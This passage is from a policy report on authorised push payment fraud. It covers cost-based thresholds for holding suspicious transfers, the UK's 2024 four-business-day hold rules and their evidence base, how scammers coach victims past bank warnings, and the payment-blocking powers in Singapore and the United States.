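where *p* is the probability that the payment is fraudulent, *L* is the loss the hold would prevent, *D* is what the delay costs an honest customer, and *R* is the cost of reviewing the payment. Solving for *p* gives the lowest probability of fraud at which the bank should step in:

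*p* > (*D* + *R*) / (*L* + *D*)

*L* is usually smaller than the payment, because a hold does not always save the money. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a study of money-laundering detection, assumes €35 for an investigation, €12 for the inconvenience to the customer and an 85 percent success rate. The table applies these figures to three payments. The last column uses a success rate of 20 percent instead, as might happen if most victims insist on paying.

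| Payment | Lowest fraud probability if holds save 85% of the money | If holds save 20% |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 48% | A hold never pays |
| €1,000 | 5.5% | 22% |
| €10,000 | 0.6% | 2.3% |

A single cutoff for all payments is therefore wasteful. A bank that holds every payment with at least a 5 percent chance of fraud will spend €47 on honest customers to prevent very small losses, while letting through large transfers that it should have held.

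*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) derives a simpler version from the bank's point of view. It assumes that a review costs the same whether or not the payment is fraudulent, and that reviewing a fraudulent payment always saves the full amount. The bank should therefore stop a payment for review when the probability of fraud exceeds the review cost divided by the payment amount. A €1,000 payment with a 10 percent chance of fraud has an expected loss of €100, so if a review costs €10, the bank should stop the payment even though it is probably honest.

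Their version leaves out the cost of delay to the customer, though they note that a bank can add it. Because the bank chooses the cutoff, it will hold too many payments if it must reimburse victims and ignores that cost. If it doesn't have to reimburse them, it has little financial reason to hold any.

The rule also requires the scores to be true probabilities. Among payments that a model scores at 10 percent, 1 in 10 should be fraudulent. A model can rank payments correctly and still give wrong probabilities, for example if its training data contained far more fraud than the bank's real traffic. If only 1 in 100 of the payments scored at 10 percent is fraudulent, the expected loss on a €1,000 payment is €10, and reviewing it gains nothing.

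A bank should also measure its trigger by value, because the loss matters so much. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) does this with "dollar recall", the share of stolen money that the model flags, and "dollar precision", the share of flagged money that is stolen. For APP scams, measuring by value gives a very different picture from counting cases. According to UK Finance's paper, purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods that never arrive, made up 55 percent of British cases in 2021 but only 15 percent of the value. Investment scams made up 6 percent of cases and 22 percent of the value. A bank that never held a purchase below £300 would miss nearly half of all scams but only a small part of the money.

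The same calculation can justify a threshold as crude as Singapore's. With the *KONTOGRAPH* costs, holding a €25,000 transfer is worthwhile if about 1 in 450 such transfers is fraudulent. But €12 is surely too low a cost for the delay when a buyer might lose a flat because her deposit arrives a day late. Zeimarani and colleagues put the harm of wrongly refusing a payment at 50 reais (about $10) plus 2 percent of the amount. If a day's delay cost 2 percent, or €500, about 1 transfer in 40 would have to be fraudulent to justify the hold. Whether the Singaporean rule is worthwhile depends more on how much the delay harms honest customers than on the exact threshold.

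### More alerts than staff can review

The formula treats each payment separately, but reviewers have limited time. In Brazil, a bank may hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes during the day and 60 at night, and if nobody has reviewed it by then, the payment goes through. A reviewer who is busy with a false alarm may therefore miss the chance to stop a real fraud.

Zeimarani and colleagues tested this by halving the simulated team from six analysts to three. They compared two policies. In one, the bank used fixed cutoffs to refuse the most suspicious payments and send others for review. In the other, the bank raised its cutoff as the queue grew. With six analysts, victims lost 12 percent of the money at risk under the fixed cutoffs and 22 percent under the adjustable one. With three, 77 percent of the alerts under the fixed cutoffs expired without a review, and losses rose to about 32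 percent, about the same as under the adjustable cutoff. The researchers assumed that every bank follows the same policy, and the results also depend on their assumptions about how quickly and accurately analysts work.

Better scheduling helped as much as hiring more analysts might have. In the simulation, 52 percent of alerts expired when the bank spread its analysts evenly over the day, but only 2 percent expired when it scheduled the same total hours to match the arrival of alerts.

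Banks can also overload their reviewers by adding triggers one at a time. Each new rule may look harmless, but a payment goes to review if it sets off any one of them. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI programs that spend money, found that seven detectors, each set to a false-positive rate of 10 percent, together sent 47 percent of activity to review. It therefore set one limit on false positives for the combined score. A bank that adds a fixed threshold like Singapore's to an existing risk score needs to do the same, or reduce the alerts from the score to make room for the new holds.

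## Holding a suspicious transfer under the United Kingdom's 2024 rules

Before October 30, 2024, the law gave British banks until the end of the next business day to decide what to do with most flagged transfers. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) extended the deadline to the end of the fourth business day for transfers that the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect.

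The Regulations allow a hold but do not require one. Banks have a financial reason to hold suspicious payments, because rules that took effect three weeks earlier make them reimburse most victims of APP fraud over Faster Payments.

### Why banks wanted more than a day

*The Payment Services Regulations 2017* require the payer's bank to credit the payee's bank by the end of the business day after it receives the order. Before the 2024 change, a bank could refuse a payment if its terms allowed, but it had few legal grounds for delaying one past this deadline. The main ground was suspected money laundering, which does not apply when a victim is sending her own legitimate savings.

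Most of the banks that supplied data for UK Finance's paper to the Treasury had therefore decided not to hold payments past the deadline. The banks that did hold them generally believed they were taking a legal risk, because a customer could complain that the bank had disobeyed her instructions.

The deadline also made it hard to involve the police. Under the Banking Protocol, a 2016 scheme, branch staff call the police if they think a customer is being scammed. Banks later extended it to phone and online payments, with officers visiting the customer at home while the bank holds the money. But police forces would not promise to visit and report back in less than 72 hours, and some banks declined to take part because waiting that long would breach the payment deadline.

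### Two conditions and four business days

A bank can use the longer hold only if it establishes reasonable grounds to suspect that the order follows fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and does so by the end of the business day after it receives the order. The table shows the deadlines for two orders, assuming that the bank's business days are Monday to Friday and there are no public holidays.

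| | Order received on Monday | Order received on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Last day to pay or refuse without grounds for suspicion | Tuesday | Friday |
| Last day to establish grounds and notify the payer | Tuesday | Friday |
| Last day for a held payment to reach the payee's bank | Friday | Wednesday of the next week |
| Longest wait after the order | 4 days | 6 days |

HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) describes the extension as a further 72 hours. This is correct for the Monday order, which can wait from the end of Tuesday to the end of Friday, but the extension for the Thursday order is five days because the weekend does not count. For an order placed in England on the Thursday before Easter, two public holidays move the final deadline to Friday of the following week, eight days after the order.

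The three extra business days allow just enough time for a police visit. If the bank refers the Monday payment to the police on Tuesday afternoon, the police's 72 hours run out on Friday afternoon, a few hours before the bank has to decide.

The second condition limits the extension's usefulness. A warning from the payee's bank on Wednesday about the Monday payment comes too late to justify a hold, because the payer's bank should already have sent or refused the money. UK Finance noted that customers often fail to answer their bank's calls or emails within 24 hours, and that scammers teach them to distrust the bank's messages. An unanswered call is weak evidence of fraud. If the bank has only that and an odd-looking payment by Tuesday night, it probably cannot use the extra days, although these are the customers it most needs more time to reach.

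### Unusual payments and suspicious ones

The Financial Conduct Authority supervises British payment firms. Its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains that reasonable grounds for suspicion must have a basis in fact and amount to more than speculation, though the bank does not have to know that a fraud has taken place. An unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious, because people with steady habits sometimes make a payment unlike their others, and some people's accounts are always erratic. An unusual payment gives the bank a reason to ask questions, and the bank must then judge whether the answers are suspicious.

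Suppose a customer who rarely spends more than £200 at a time sends £9,000 to a new payee on a Monday, and the bank calls her that afternoon. She says she is paying for a kitchen, and the name she typed matches the name on the account. The payment is unusual but has an ordinary explanation, so the bank should send it by Tuesday night. If she instead refuses to explain it, or the payee's bank reports that the account keeps receiving money and quickly passing it on, the bank has a factual basis for suspicion and can hold the payment until Friday.

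Both of these warning signs were on a list of risk factors in the FCA's *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024), the consultation on the guidance. The list also included a payee name that does not match the account, if the payment's size or purpose is also out of character. The FCA removed the list from the final version. Most respondents who commented on the list wanted it changed or deleted, arguing that it left out important types of fraud and would soon be out of date, and that banks might feel obliged to hold any payment that matched an item. Others wanted to keep it as a safeguard against delays to honest payments.

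The critics were probably right that criminals would adapt faster than the FCA could revise the list. But the FCA wanted firms to adopt a similar approach, which is harder without a common list. Two banks can now treat the same payment differently and both claim to follow the guidance.

The guidance also sets no minimum probability of fraud. Under it, banks should take account of their detection software, but it does not specify whether a high risk score is enough by itself. In the Pay.UK trial, about one alert in six was correct. A suspicion can be reasonable even if it usually turns out to be wrong, so that rate does not rule out relying on the score. A bank would still have a stronger case if it could point to the facts behind the score, such as the payee's account history, and it will need those facts anyway to explain the hold to the customer.

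According to HM Treasury, the conditions prevent banks from using the hold to slow down whole categories of payment. Newer payment firms had feared that banks would routinely delay transfers to them. In Vixio's *UK's 72-Hour Payment Delay Rules Disappoint Industry* (2024), John Burns, a former regulator who now advises such firms, says that a destination at a financial technology firm would not by itself justify a hold. A bank that has other reasons for suspicion can still count the destination as evidence. UK Finance reported that many large banks saw around half of their scam payments go first to firms outside the name-checking service.

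### What a bank must do during a hold

The bank may use the extra days only to contact the payer or a relevant third party, such as the police or the payee's bank, to find out whether it should make the payment. If the customer sends the kitchen company's invoice on Wednesday morning and the bank is satisfied, the bank must release the money then. The FCA says a bank cannot adopt a policy of waiting until the fourth day. India's proposed one-hour lag, by contrast, would have given payers time to think even if nobody contacted them.

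A bank's questions may also change the customer's mind. The Treasury hoped that the extra time would help banks "break the spell" of the fraudster. In *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud*, the barristers Evans and Patel (2024) likewise describe the delay as time for the customer to reconsider and cancel her order. She normally needs her bank's consent to cancel an order it has already received, but a bank that suspects fraud has good reason to agree.

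Payment firms asked the FCA to confirm that they could use the hold to dissuade a customer from paying, because they worried that a customer whose payment was refused would make it through another provider. The FCA answered more narrowly that the rules do not prevent a bank from trying to deter the customer from paying by another means. Firms also asked what to do if they were still suspicious on the fourth day but had found no further evidence. The FCA replied that a hold does not change a bank's power to refuse a payment. The bank therefore cannot wait for more evidence and has to either send the money or refuse the order under the terms of the account.

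The bank must tell the payer that it is holding the payment, why, and what it needs from her. It must do so as soon as possible, and no later than the end of the business day after it received the order. The bank has the same deadline for establishing grounds for the hold, so if it received the order on Monday and becomes suspicious late on Tuesday, it has to notify her that day. The FCA expects the bank to explain the risks it has identified even if it needs no information from her. If the bank tells a deceived customer only that her payment is under review, she has no reason to doubt the scammer's story.

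The FCA also expects the bank to tell the payer its final decision, and thinks banks will probably need branch staff or a phone line to answer questions. Despite its duty to notify the payer, the bank must not do so where a notice would break the law, for example by tipping off a suspect, and should not do so if its enquiries lead it to suspect that the payer is involved in the fraud.

During the hold, the money stays in the payer's account and should continue to earn any interest, but she cannot spend it. The bank has to cover any interest or charges she incurs because of the delay, whether or not it eventually makes the payment. For example, if the delay makes her credit card payment late and the card company charges her a £12 late fee and £20 in interest, the bank owes her £32.

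The bank does not have to compensate her for a lost opportunity, so if she was buying shares and the price rose during the hold, she bears the loss. Alex Reddish of Tribe Payments, a payments technology company, warned in Vixio's article that delays could lead to late fees, penalties and damaged credit records. The compensation rule covers the fees and penalties but not the harm to a credit record.

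The Treasury expects this liability to encourage banks to use holds carefully, but the incentive is weak where a delay can do the most harm. A home buyer whose deposit arrives late could lose the house, and the bank might owe her nothing under this rule. The liability therefore does little to stop banks from holding too many honest payments when they must reimburse fraud victims.

### Which transfers the rule covers

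The longer hold applies to sterling transfers within the UK that the payer has authorized and the payee did not initiate. It does not cover card purchases, international transfers or paper payment orders. Consumers, charities and the smallest businesses cannot opt out, but larger businesses can if their bank agrees, which may suit a company that must pay its suppliers on time.

The Regulations require only that the order follows fraud by someone other than the payer, so the suspected fraudster does not have to be the payee. This appears to cover a transfer to the customer's own account at a cryptocurrency exchange if the bank suspects that a scammer told her to move the money there. UK Finance describes an investment scam in which the victim did this before sending the money on to the criminals.

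The rule does not apply if the bank suspects the payer of the fraud. A bank that thinks its customer is a mule passing on stolen money has to act under money-laundering law instead. The two laws have separate tests, and a bank that holds a victim's payment does not automatically have to file a money-laundering report.

### Payments started through open banking

Open banking lets a customer authorize another firm to send a payment order to her bank. Online shops use it to offer "pay by bank" at checkout. If she buys a £600 bicycle this way, the 2024 rule applies because her bank is sending a push payment, even though she started the payment on the shop's website. The rule does not apply to card payments.

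Some respondents to the FCA's consultation explained how a hold could disrupt such a purchase. The customer thinks she has paid, but the shop has not received the money, assumes she canceled and does not send the bicycle. The payment arrives days later. The open-banking firm cannot cancel the order during the hold and may have to wait until the fourth day to learn the outcome.

These respondents asked the FCA to exempt open-banking payments, or at least to have banks consider the extra regulation of open-banking firms when deciding whether to hold a payment. They also wanted banks to notify the open-banking firm at the same time as the customer and to report delays separately for each payment channel. Other respondents objected that having to notify another firm would put more pressure on small banks during an investigation and could tip off the customer.

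The FCA answered that it could not exempt any type of payment through guidance and had no power to change the cancellation rules. It did not require banks to notify open-banking firms, but promised to consider this in its wider open-banking policy. It expects banks to treat payments made through these firms like any others unless they have "objective and duly evidenced reasons" for treating them differently. Banks may also contact the open-banking firm during their enquiries.

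The equal-treatment rule deals with the risk that banks will single out payments from competitors, but a shop still cannot tell whether a payment is late or canceled. The number of purchases affected may be small, because UK Finance expected banks to settle most questions about cheap purchases within a day. Even so, a shop choosing between cards and open banking will notice that only open banking can leave an order in doubt for four business days. This works against the UK government's own policy, since its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) supports paying directly from a bank account as a competitor to cards.

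### The evidence for a longer hold

The Treasury asked UK Finance for any analysis of how the length of a delay affects the amount of fraud prevented. UK Finance had none, and instead supplied figures from two unnamed banks on how long they took to resolve alerts.

The first bank was willing to hold payments past the old deadline. It resolved 92 percent of its confirmed scam alerts on the same day, 2 percent on the next business day, 2 percent the day after that, and 3 percent later. (The figures add up to 99 percent, presumably because of rounding.) About 5 percent therefore took longer than the old law allowed.

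The second bank never held payments past the deadline. It resolved 62 percent of its alerts in time and canceled the payments behind the other 38 percent, which were still unresolved. Customers resubmitted the payments behind 8 percent of all alerts, and the bank did not know what happened to those behind the remaining 30 percent.

Based on the first bank's figures, extra time appears to matter in about 1 confirmed scam in 20. These may well be the most expensive cases, since UK Finance says investment and romance scams take longest to resolve, but it gave no amounts. The figures do not show that the bank would have lost this money under a strict deadline, because it could have refused the payments. They also do not show how long the slowest cases took, so four business days might have been enough for nearly all of them or for very few.

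The second bank's 38 percent is even harder to interpret. Canceling a payment to a scammer is a success if the victim does not try again. The missing 30 points could include victims who realized they were being scammed, customers who gave up on legitimate payments, and people from either group who paid through another provider. UK Finance argues that a longer hold is often less harmful than a cancellation. This is plausible for a legitimate payment with no urgent deadline, but for a victim it depends on whether the bank can use the extra time to persuade her that the payment is a scam.

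The difference between 92 and 62 percent does not show that the first bank was faster, because its figures appear to cover only alerts that turned out to be scams, while the second bank's cover all alerts. UK Finance also did not state how many alerts either bank received, or over what period. The two banks' figures show that some cases take more than a day, but not how much fraud the extension would prevent nationally.

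The 72-hour police response is a stronger argument for the extension, because banks could not make use of it under the old deadline. Without such help, few victims are likely to discover the fraud in time. At one large bank in 2021, customers took an average of 5.6 days to report scams in which criminals posed as police or bank staff, and 53 days to report investment scams. Some customers keep paying even after the police have spoken to them.

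The government's estimate of the benefits also relied heavily on UK Finance data. The memorandum gives a net benefit of £115.5 million over ten years, with a range of £38.5 million to £231 million. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which reviews the government's impact assessments, examined the calculation in its review, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). The first version had greatly overstated the number of payments that trigger alerts because of a spreadsheet error. Correcting the error accounted for most of the fall in the estimated benefit to business from £33.1 million to £9.3 million a year.

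The committee accepted the revised assessment but wanted the Treasury to consider alternatives to three extra days. It also rated the discussion of wider effects as weak, particularly because it did not address competition. By the committee's figures, the total benefit was £87.7 million in 2019 prices. Banks would save £86.3 million on reimbursement, and victims would save £1.4 million on the excess, the part of a loss that a bank need not refund. These savings add up to the total, so the estimate subtracts nothing for the inconvenience to honest customers whose payments are late.

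### Changes and monitoring since 2024

The rule's text had not changed by August 2026, but the Treasury may hand responsibility for it to the FCA. In a July 2026 consultation, the government asked which payment requirements should remain in legislation and which the FCA should set. It mentioned the 2024 hold as a recent reform and did not propose changing it. If the four-day limit became an FCA rule, the FCA could revise it without waiting for the Treasury to amend the law. The *Payments Forward Plan* (2026), an official timetable for payments reform, schedules the government's response to the consultation for the last quarter of 2026.

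The FCA planned to start by asking firms to submit data voluntarily and then consult on a permanent system, though some respondents had wanted mandatory reporting from the start. The measures the FCA suggested include how many delayed payments banks later complete, how many they identify as fraudulent during the extra time, and how long the delays last. Banks should already be recording the grounds for each hold, its length and outcome, the value of the payment, and whether the customer was vulnerable. The Treasury's economic secretary told Parliament in June that the Treasury collects no data on how the rule is used (Blake, 2026, *Payments*).

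APP fraud losses have continued to rise, reaching £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22 percent from a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Losses might have risen further without the longer hold, so the increase does not show that it failed. The government's 2026 Fraud Strategy also gives the FCA the task of developing best-practice guidance on preventing APP fraud and the use of mule accounts, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Banks*.

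## Customers who insist on paying after a scammer has coached them

When a bank holds a suspicious transfer and asks the customer about it, a scammer may already have told her that the bank will call, what it will ask and how she should answer.

*The Psychology of Scams*, a study by the British consumer group Which?, describes this coaching from the victims' side. In July and August 2022, a research agency interviewed 20 people who had lost at least £500 by bank transfer, five each from impersonation, investment, purchase and romance scams. Interviewers spent half an hour getting to know each victim and 90 minutes going through the scam. Because everyone in the sample had paid, the interviews show how coaching works but not how often a bank's warning stops a coached customer from paying. Which? was also campaigning for compulsory reimbursement at the time, so it had a reason to emphasize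 how little the victims could have done.

### How coaching defeats a hold

The scammer first gives the customer a reason to hurry. Ruth, 54 (Which? changed the names), got a call one Saturday afternoon from a man who said he worked in her bank's fraud department and that her money was in danger. When she asked how she could know he wasn't a fraudster, he called it a good question and read out her recent transactions, and she believed him.

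A scammer has to keep other people away from the customer, since a relative or friend might recognize the scam. Aliyah, 19, sent her sister out of the room because a caller posing as her bank said the matter was private. An investment scammer told Remi, 30, that only ten people could take part, so Remi kept the offer to himself. Francesca, 63, hid an online romance from her family without being told to, because she thought they would find her desperate.

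A scammer can easily predict a bank's warnings by making a payment himself to see them. Ruth's caller described each screen of her banking app before it appeared and told her which button to press, including on the fraud warning. The warning made him more convincing because he had predicted it correctly. Aliyah's caller said that she would see a warning on her first payment and that he would remove it for the next one. The warning did disappear, but only because her bank did not repeat it for a payee she had already paid.

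Coaching can also defeat alerts that a bank sends only when it detects something suspicious. *Bank of America imposters renew Zelle scam, telling victims 'ignore fraud warnings'* (Koury, 2023) describes a San Francisco woman whose caller told her to expect a text about a possible scam and not to worry about it. The real alert arrived, followed by a message asking whether she still wanted to proceed. She replied "yes" and lost $5,500.

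If the bank asks what the payment is for, the customer may lie. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, warns that scammers tell victims to lie so that the bank will not stop the transfer. Bella, 29, thought she was investing in cryptocurrency. The scammers told her to leave the words "coin" and "crypto" out of the payment reference, saying that some countries restrict such trading. The precaution seemed sensible, so she followed it and hid the detail that might have alarmed her bank. A false but ordinary explanation is worse for the bank than no explanation, because it removes some of the bank's grounds for a hold.

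The FTC says a scammer may try to keep the victim on the phone. The scammer can then find out what questions appear in the bank's app and supply the answers, and the victim has no quiet moment to doubt the story.

Even so, a hold can outlast some of these deceptions. Ruth's caller reassured her by saying he had booked her an appointment at her branch on Monday. She went, found there was no appointment and realized what had happened. If her bank had held the £9,000 until Monday evening, she would probably have canceled the payment herself. Lyla, 41, sent £3,000 to someone who had taken over her sister's phone number, and did not find out until she saw her sister several weeks later. A hold of a few days would not have helped her unless someone had persuaded her to call her sister.

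Asking customers whether they are sure adds little protection. When a cashier asked Susan, 64, a similar question, she was certain she was helping her daughter. A bank might learn more by asking customers whether anyone has told them what to say, or whether they have spoken to the payee in person. The scammer can prepare them for those questions too, but each extra lie he asks them to tell makes his story harder to believe.

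### Three cases from the banks

UK Finance, a trade body, described three customers in its paper to the Treasury. It was arguing for longer holds and chose cases that supported them.

Mrs M, 82, called her bank to approve a £475,000 transfer to a 62-year-old friend who, she said, could not get a mortgage. The bank suspected a romance scam and refused. She suggested a joint mortgage, then offered to buy the house herself and share the ownership with him. When the bank turned down every plan, she asked it to return the money to the investment bank it had come from, so she could pay him from there. The bank called the investment bank, which had received much the same request and also refused to pay him. Police then visited her at home and, with her family's help, convinced her that it was a scam.

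The second customer tried to add a payee for an investment. The bank was not satisfied after speaking to him by phone, and he refused to come to a branch, so it sent the police to his home. He was hostile, but the officer learned enough to be confident that the investment was a scam. The customer still wanted to pay. His wife, who had known nothing about it, asked the officer to come back the next day, when their son would be there. After that visit, the customer called the bank to thank it.

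The third customer, 76, had answered a newspaper advertisement about making money from bitcoin. She opened genuine cryptocurrency accounts, moved money into them and sent it on to the scammers. Her bank blocked her account several times, and each time she went to the branch and had the block removed. She kept paying even after police met her there. She lost £262,000 and realized it only when the scammers stopped replying.

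The three cases support involving other people more than they support longer delays, although UK Finance uses the third to show that a longer delay might have helped. Delay alone did not change Mrs M's mind, and she spent the time looking for other ways to pay. Relatives took part in both successes, and UK Finance mentions none in the failure. Three selected cases cannot prove that relatives caused the successes, but the GAO's survey also suggests that victims often keep their money when someone else steps in.

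Mrs M's case also shows a weakness of any hold by a single bank. If the investment bank had been less careful, she could have paid from there. Her own bank knew to call the investment bank only because she had told them her plan.

### Do warnings change what people do?

*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) reports a randomized experiment in which British adults decided whether to make three payments in a simulated banking app: a bill for a new kitchen, a secondhand laptop and a tax demand. One of the three requests was fraudulent and contained clues that it was. Participants earned more by paying the honest requests and refusing the fraudulent one. Each of the 8,958 people who finished the experiment saw one of eight versions of the app.

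With a version much like the apps that banks already used, 22 percent of participants made the fraudulent payment, and they completed 57 percent of the honest ones. The researchers then tried three changes:

- **Stronger wording.** Messages that stressed how much the customer could lose reduced fraudulent payments by about a fifth. The effect was no longer significant when the fraud was the third payment, apparently because participants had stopped paying attention.
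- **Targeted warnings.** Showing warnings mainly on risky payments did not significantly reduce fraud, but participants completed 8 percentage points more of the honest payments.
- **Prominent buttons to cancel, postpone or call the bank.** These reduced fraudulent payments by 12 points but honest ones by 14.

Targeted warnings and prominent buttons worked best together. With both, only 4 percent of participants made the fraudulent payment, while participants completed 50 percent of the honest payments. The buttons, unlike the wording, gave participants a way to act on their doubts, and they were particularly effective for people aged 55 and over.

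If a bank showed the combined version on 100 scams and 500 honest payments, the ratio in Pay.UK's pilot, and the proportional effects were the same, it would stop about 80 of the scams and put off about 60 of the honest payers. The estimate of 60 may be too high, because the researchers had told participants that some requests might not be genuine, which probably made them wary of all three requests. The estimate of 80 is almost certainly too high for coached customers, because nobody had called the participants to tell them to expect a warning and ignore it, and none of them had a romantic attachment to the payee.

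The choices were therefore hypothetical, although participants had money at stake. Akesson and colleagues explain that a trial in a live app might need many millions of payments, because fraud is so rare and banks do not detect all of it. A later review by Axiom Economics for Britain's payments regulator, *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), found relatively little research on whether such measures work in real settings. *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App*, a trial that researchers at the Central Bank of Ireland and Trinity College Dublin planned for December 2024 to May 2025, also uses a simulated app. It was designed to compare general advice, advice about a specific scam and a visual warning, each shown just before the customer confirms.

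The available figures on real payments lack a comparison group. *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments*, from the Australian bank NAB, reports that customers abandoned A$48.5 million of payments in November and December 2024 after seeing an alert. Some of that money was surely on its way to scammers, but some of the payments must have been legitimate, and some customers may have paid in another way. The total also leaves out customers who saw the alert and paid anyway, the group a bank most needs to know about.

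### Who may overrule the customer

If a customer still insists on paying after being warned, Britain, Singapore and the United States differ on who decides whether the payment may go ahead.

| | Who decides | Which customers | Longest stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK bank hold | The bank | Any payer, if the bank reasonably suspects fraud by someone else | Until the fourth business day, when the bank must pay or refuse |
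| Singapore restriction order | A police officer | Anyone the police reasonably believe will give money to a scammer | 30 days, with up to five extensions of 30 days |
| US securities firm hold | The firm | People aged 65 and over, and adults whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests | 55 business days |

In Britain, the Banking Protocol brings in a police officer to talk to the customer, but the officer's role is to persuade. In UK Finance's second case, the officer was confident that the investment was a scam, but the customer could still say that he wanted to pay. The bank stops the payment by refusing to make it, but its refusal does not bind other banks.

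Singapore went further in January 2025, when its parliament passed a law that lets police block a customer's payments. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* reports that the minister presenting the law cited a 64-year-old woman who had given S$400,000 to a supposed lover. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) explains that since July 1, 2025, police have been able to order banks to stop a person's transfers, cash machine withdrawals and use of credit if they reasonably believe that the person will otherwise pay a scammer. The police must also consider the order necessary to protect the person, and may issue it only after other attempts to convince the person have failed.

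The order goes by default to all seven major retail banks, so the customer cannot pay from another account, as Mrs M tried to do. It covers loans because a scammer who has taken someone's savings may next tell her to borrow. She can apply to the police for money for bills and daily expenses. The order cannot stop her from handing over valuables she already owns, and Singapore's police report that scammers now collect gold and luxury watches as well as cash.

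Police have rarely used the power. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) counts 18 orders in the law's first year. In the first half of 2026 alone, victims reported about 13,600 scams in which they had made the transfers themselves. Most of those victims would not have qualified for an order, because they had already paid by the time anyone noticed or stopped once someone explained the scam. The small number of orders suggests that police do treat them as a last resort.

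By February 15, 2026, police had lifted one of the first 12 orders because the person was no longer at risk, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Two had ended after all five extensions, a total of six months, and nine were still in force. The ministry did not say whether the two people whose orders ran out had stopped believing the scammer. If they had not, six months was too short. Ten of the 12 people had asked for money for daily expenses, and police had approved it. A member of parliament suggested replacing the separate application for each withdrawal with spending limits, but the ministry decided not to pursue this for now because banks would have to make major changes to their systems.

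### American holds and trusted contacts

American securities firms have had a similar power since February 2018 under Rule 2165 of FINRA, the industry body that regulates brokers. A firm may stop a withdrawal if it reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting a customer in one of the protected groups set out by the SEC (2021), the federal securities regulator. Since March 2022, it may also stop a sale of securities, so it can step in before the customer turns her savings into cash.

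FINRA's *Attachment A* (2022) lists the conditions for a hold. The firm must start an internal review immediately. Within two business days, it must notify the customer's trusted contact and everyone authorized to use the account, except anyone it cannot reach or suspects of the exploitation. The hold lasts up to 15 business days. The firm can add 10 more if its review supports the suspicion, which brings the total to five weeks. It can add another 30 only if it has also reported the case to a state regulator, a state agency or a court.

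A trusted contact is someone the customer names in advance, such as a daughter or a friend. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-11*, brokers must make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact for each customer's account. Unlike someone with a power of attorney, the contact has no control over the money, but the firm may tell them about its concerns. The customer can then hear those concerns from someone she already trusts, even if a scammer has told her to keep the payment secret.

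The rule permits holds but does not require them. Many states have passed similar laws that also cover investment advisers, based on a model that state securities regulators approved in 2016. Carlin, Umar and Yi (2022), in *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, studied whether these optional powers make a difference. Thirty states had them by the end of 2020. Because states adopted them at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each adopting state with the change elsewhere over the same months.

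The first measure was the number of suspected cases of elder exploitation that financial firms reported to the US Treasury, by county and month, from 2014 to 2020. After a state adopted the powers, reports fell by 0.186 per county per month relative to other states, or 14 percent of the average. The effect grew from 9 percent after one year to 23 percent after two. This growth makes it less likely that the laws only scared off abusers for a while, because that effect should have faded.

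Fewer reports could also mean that a call to a trusted contact had cleared up the suspicion, so the firm had nothing to report. The researchers checked police data on financial crimes in which victims had lost money. Relative to crimes against people aged 50 to 64 in the same state, crimes against people aged 65 and over fell by about 4 percent of the average after one year and 7 percent after two. The reduction was larger for losses above $700. These smaller percentages are probably the better estimate of how much theft the laws prevented, although many police forces did not contribute data.

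The study provides stronger evidence that the powers the laws gave brokers and advisers work against relatives and caregivers who steal than against scammers who coach customers over the phone. Reports to the Treasury fell among banks, which mostly report theft by relatives and caregivers, but not among money transfer firms and similar businesses, which mostly report overseas scams. The laws may not have reached those businesses, because they employ few brokers and advisers with these powers.

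The study also cannot separate the effect of holds from that of phone calls, because the laws introduced both at once. Alabama's chief securities regulator told the researchers that calling the trusted contact resolves nine cases in ten and that a hold is the last resort. The reduction in reports was also larger where older people had fewer social ties, as one would expect if the laws provided a second opinion that those people otherwise lacked.

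A trusted contact can be the thief. Carlin and colleagues cite a federal review of 1,051 elder exploitation cases, in which 36 percent involved a relative. Average losses were $50,200 when the victim knew the perpetrator and $17,000 when the perpetrator was a stranger. The exception for a suspected contact is therefore essential, but it works only if the firm notices that the contact may be involved. The researchers also looked for abuse by advisers and found no increase in regulatory action against them.

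### Whose decision is it?

The objection to all these powers is that the money belongs to the customer. Adults are normally free to lend to unreliable friends and make terrible investments. When Singapore's parliament debated restriction orders, Yip Hon Weng supported them but called them "highly intrusive" because they remove "personal agency", according to *To fight scams, banks and the authorities now have more control* (2025), a report by the broadcaster CNA. The bank is also not a neutral judge, since it may have to reimburse a victim.

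Defenders answer that a deceived customer misunderstands the choice she is making. Mrs M wanted to house a friend, but the payment would have gone to a criminal. A block also lets the customer pay later if she turns out to be right, whereas a completed payment to a scammer usually can't be recovered. Some evidence suggests that customers come to agree. A member of DBS's anti-scam team told CNA that "quite a number of customers", including some who had argued with staff, call back within the 24-hour hold to cancel.

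This reply justifies stopping a customer who has the facts wrong, but not one who knows the facts and accepts the risk. On the phone, the two can sound identical. Cutting a customer off from her savings for six months therefore requires much stronger evidence than a day's delay, and a way for her to challenge the decision. Singapore's law provides only a weak appeal process. She can appeal only to the Commissioner of Police, whose force issued the order. The order stays in effect during the appeal, and the commissioner's decision is final. Kelvin Law, an accounting academic quoted by CNA, proposes creating an independent body to handle wrongful delays and publishing quarterly figures on how often holds stop honest payments.

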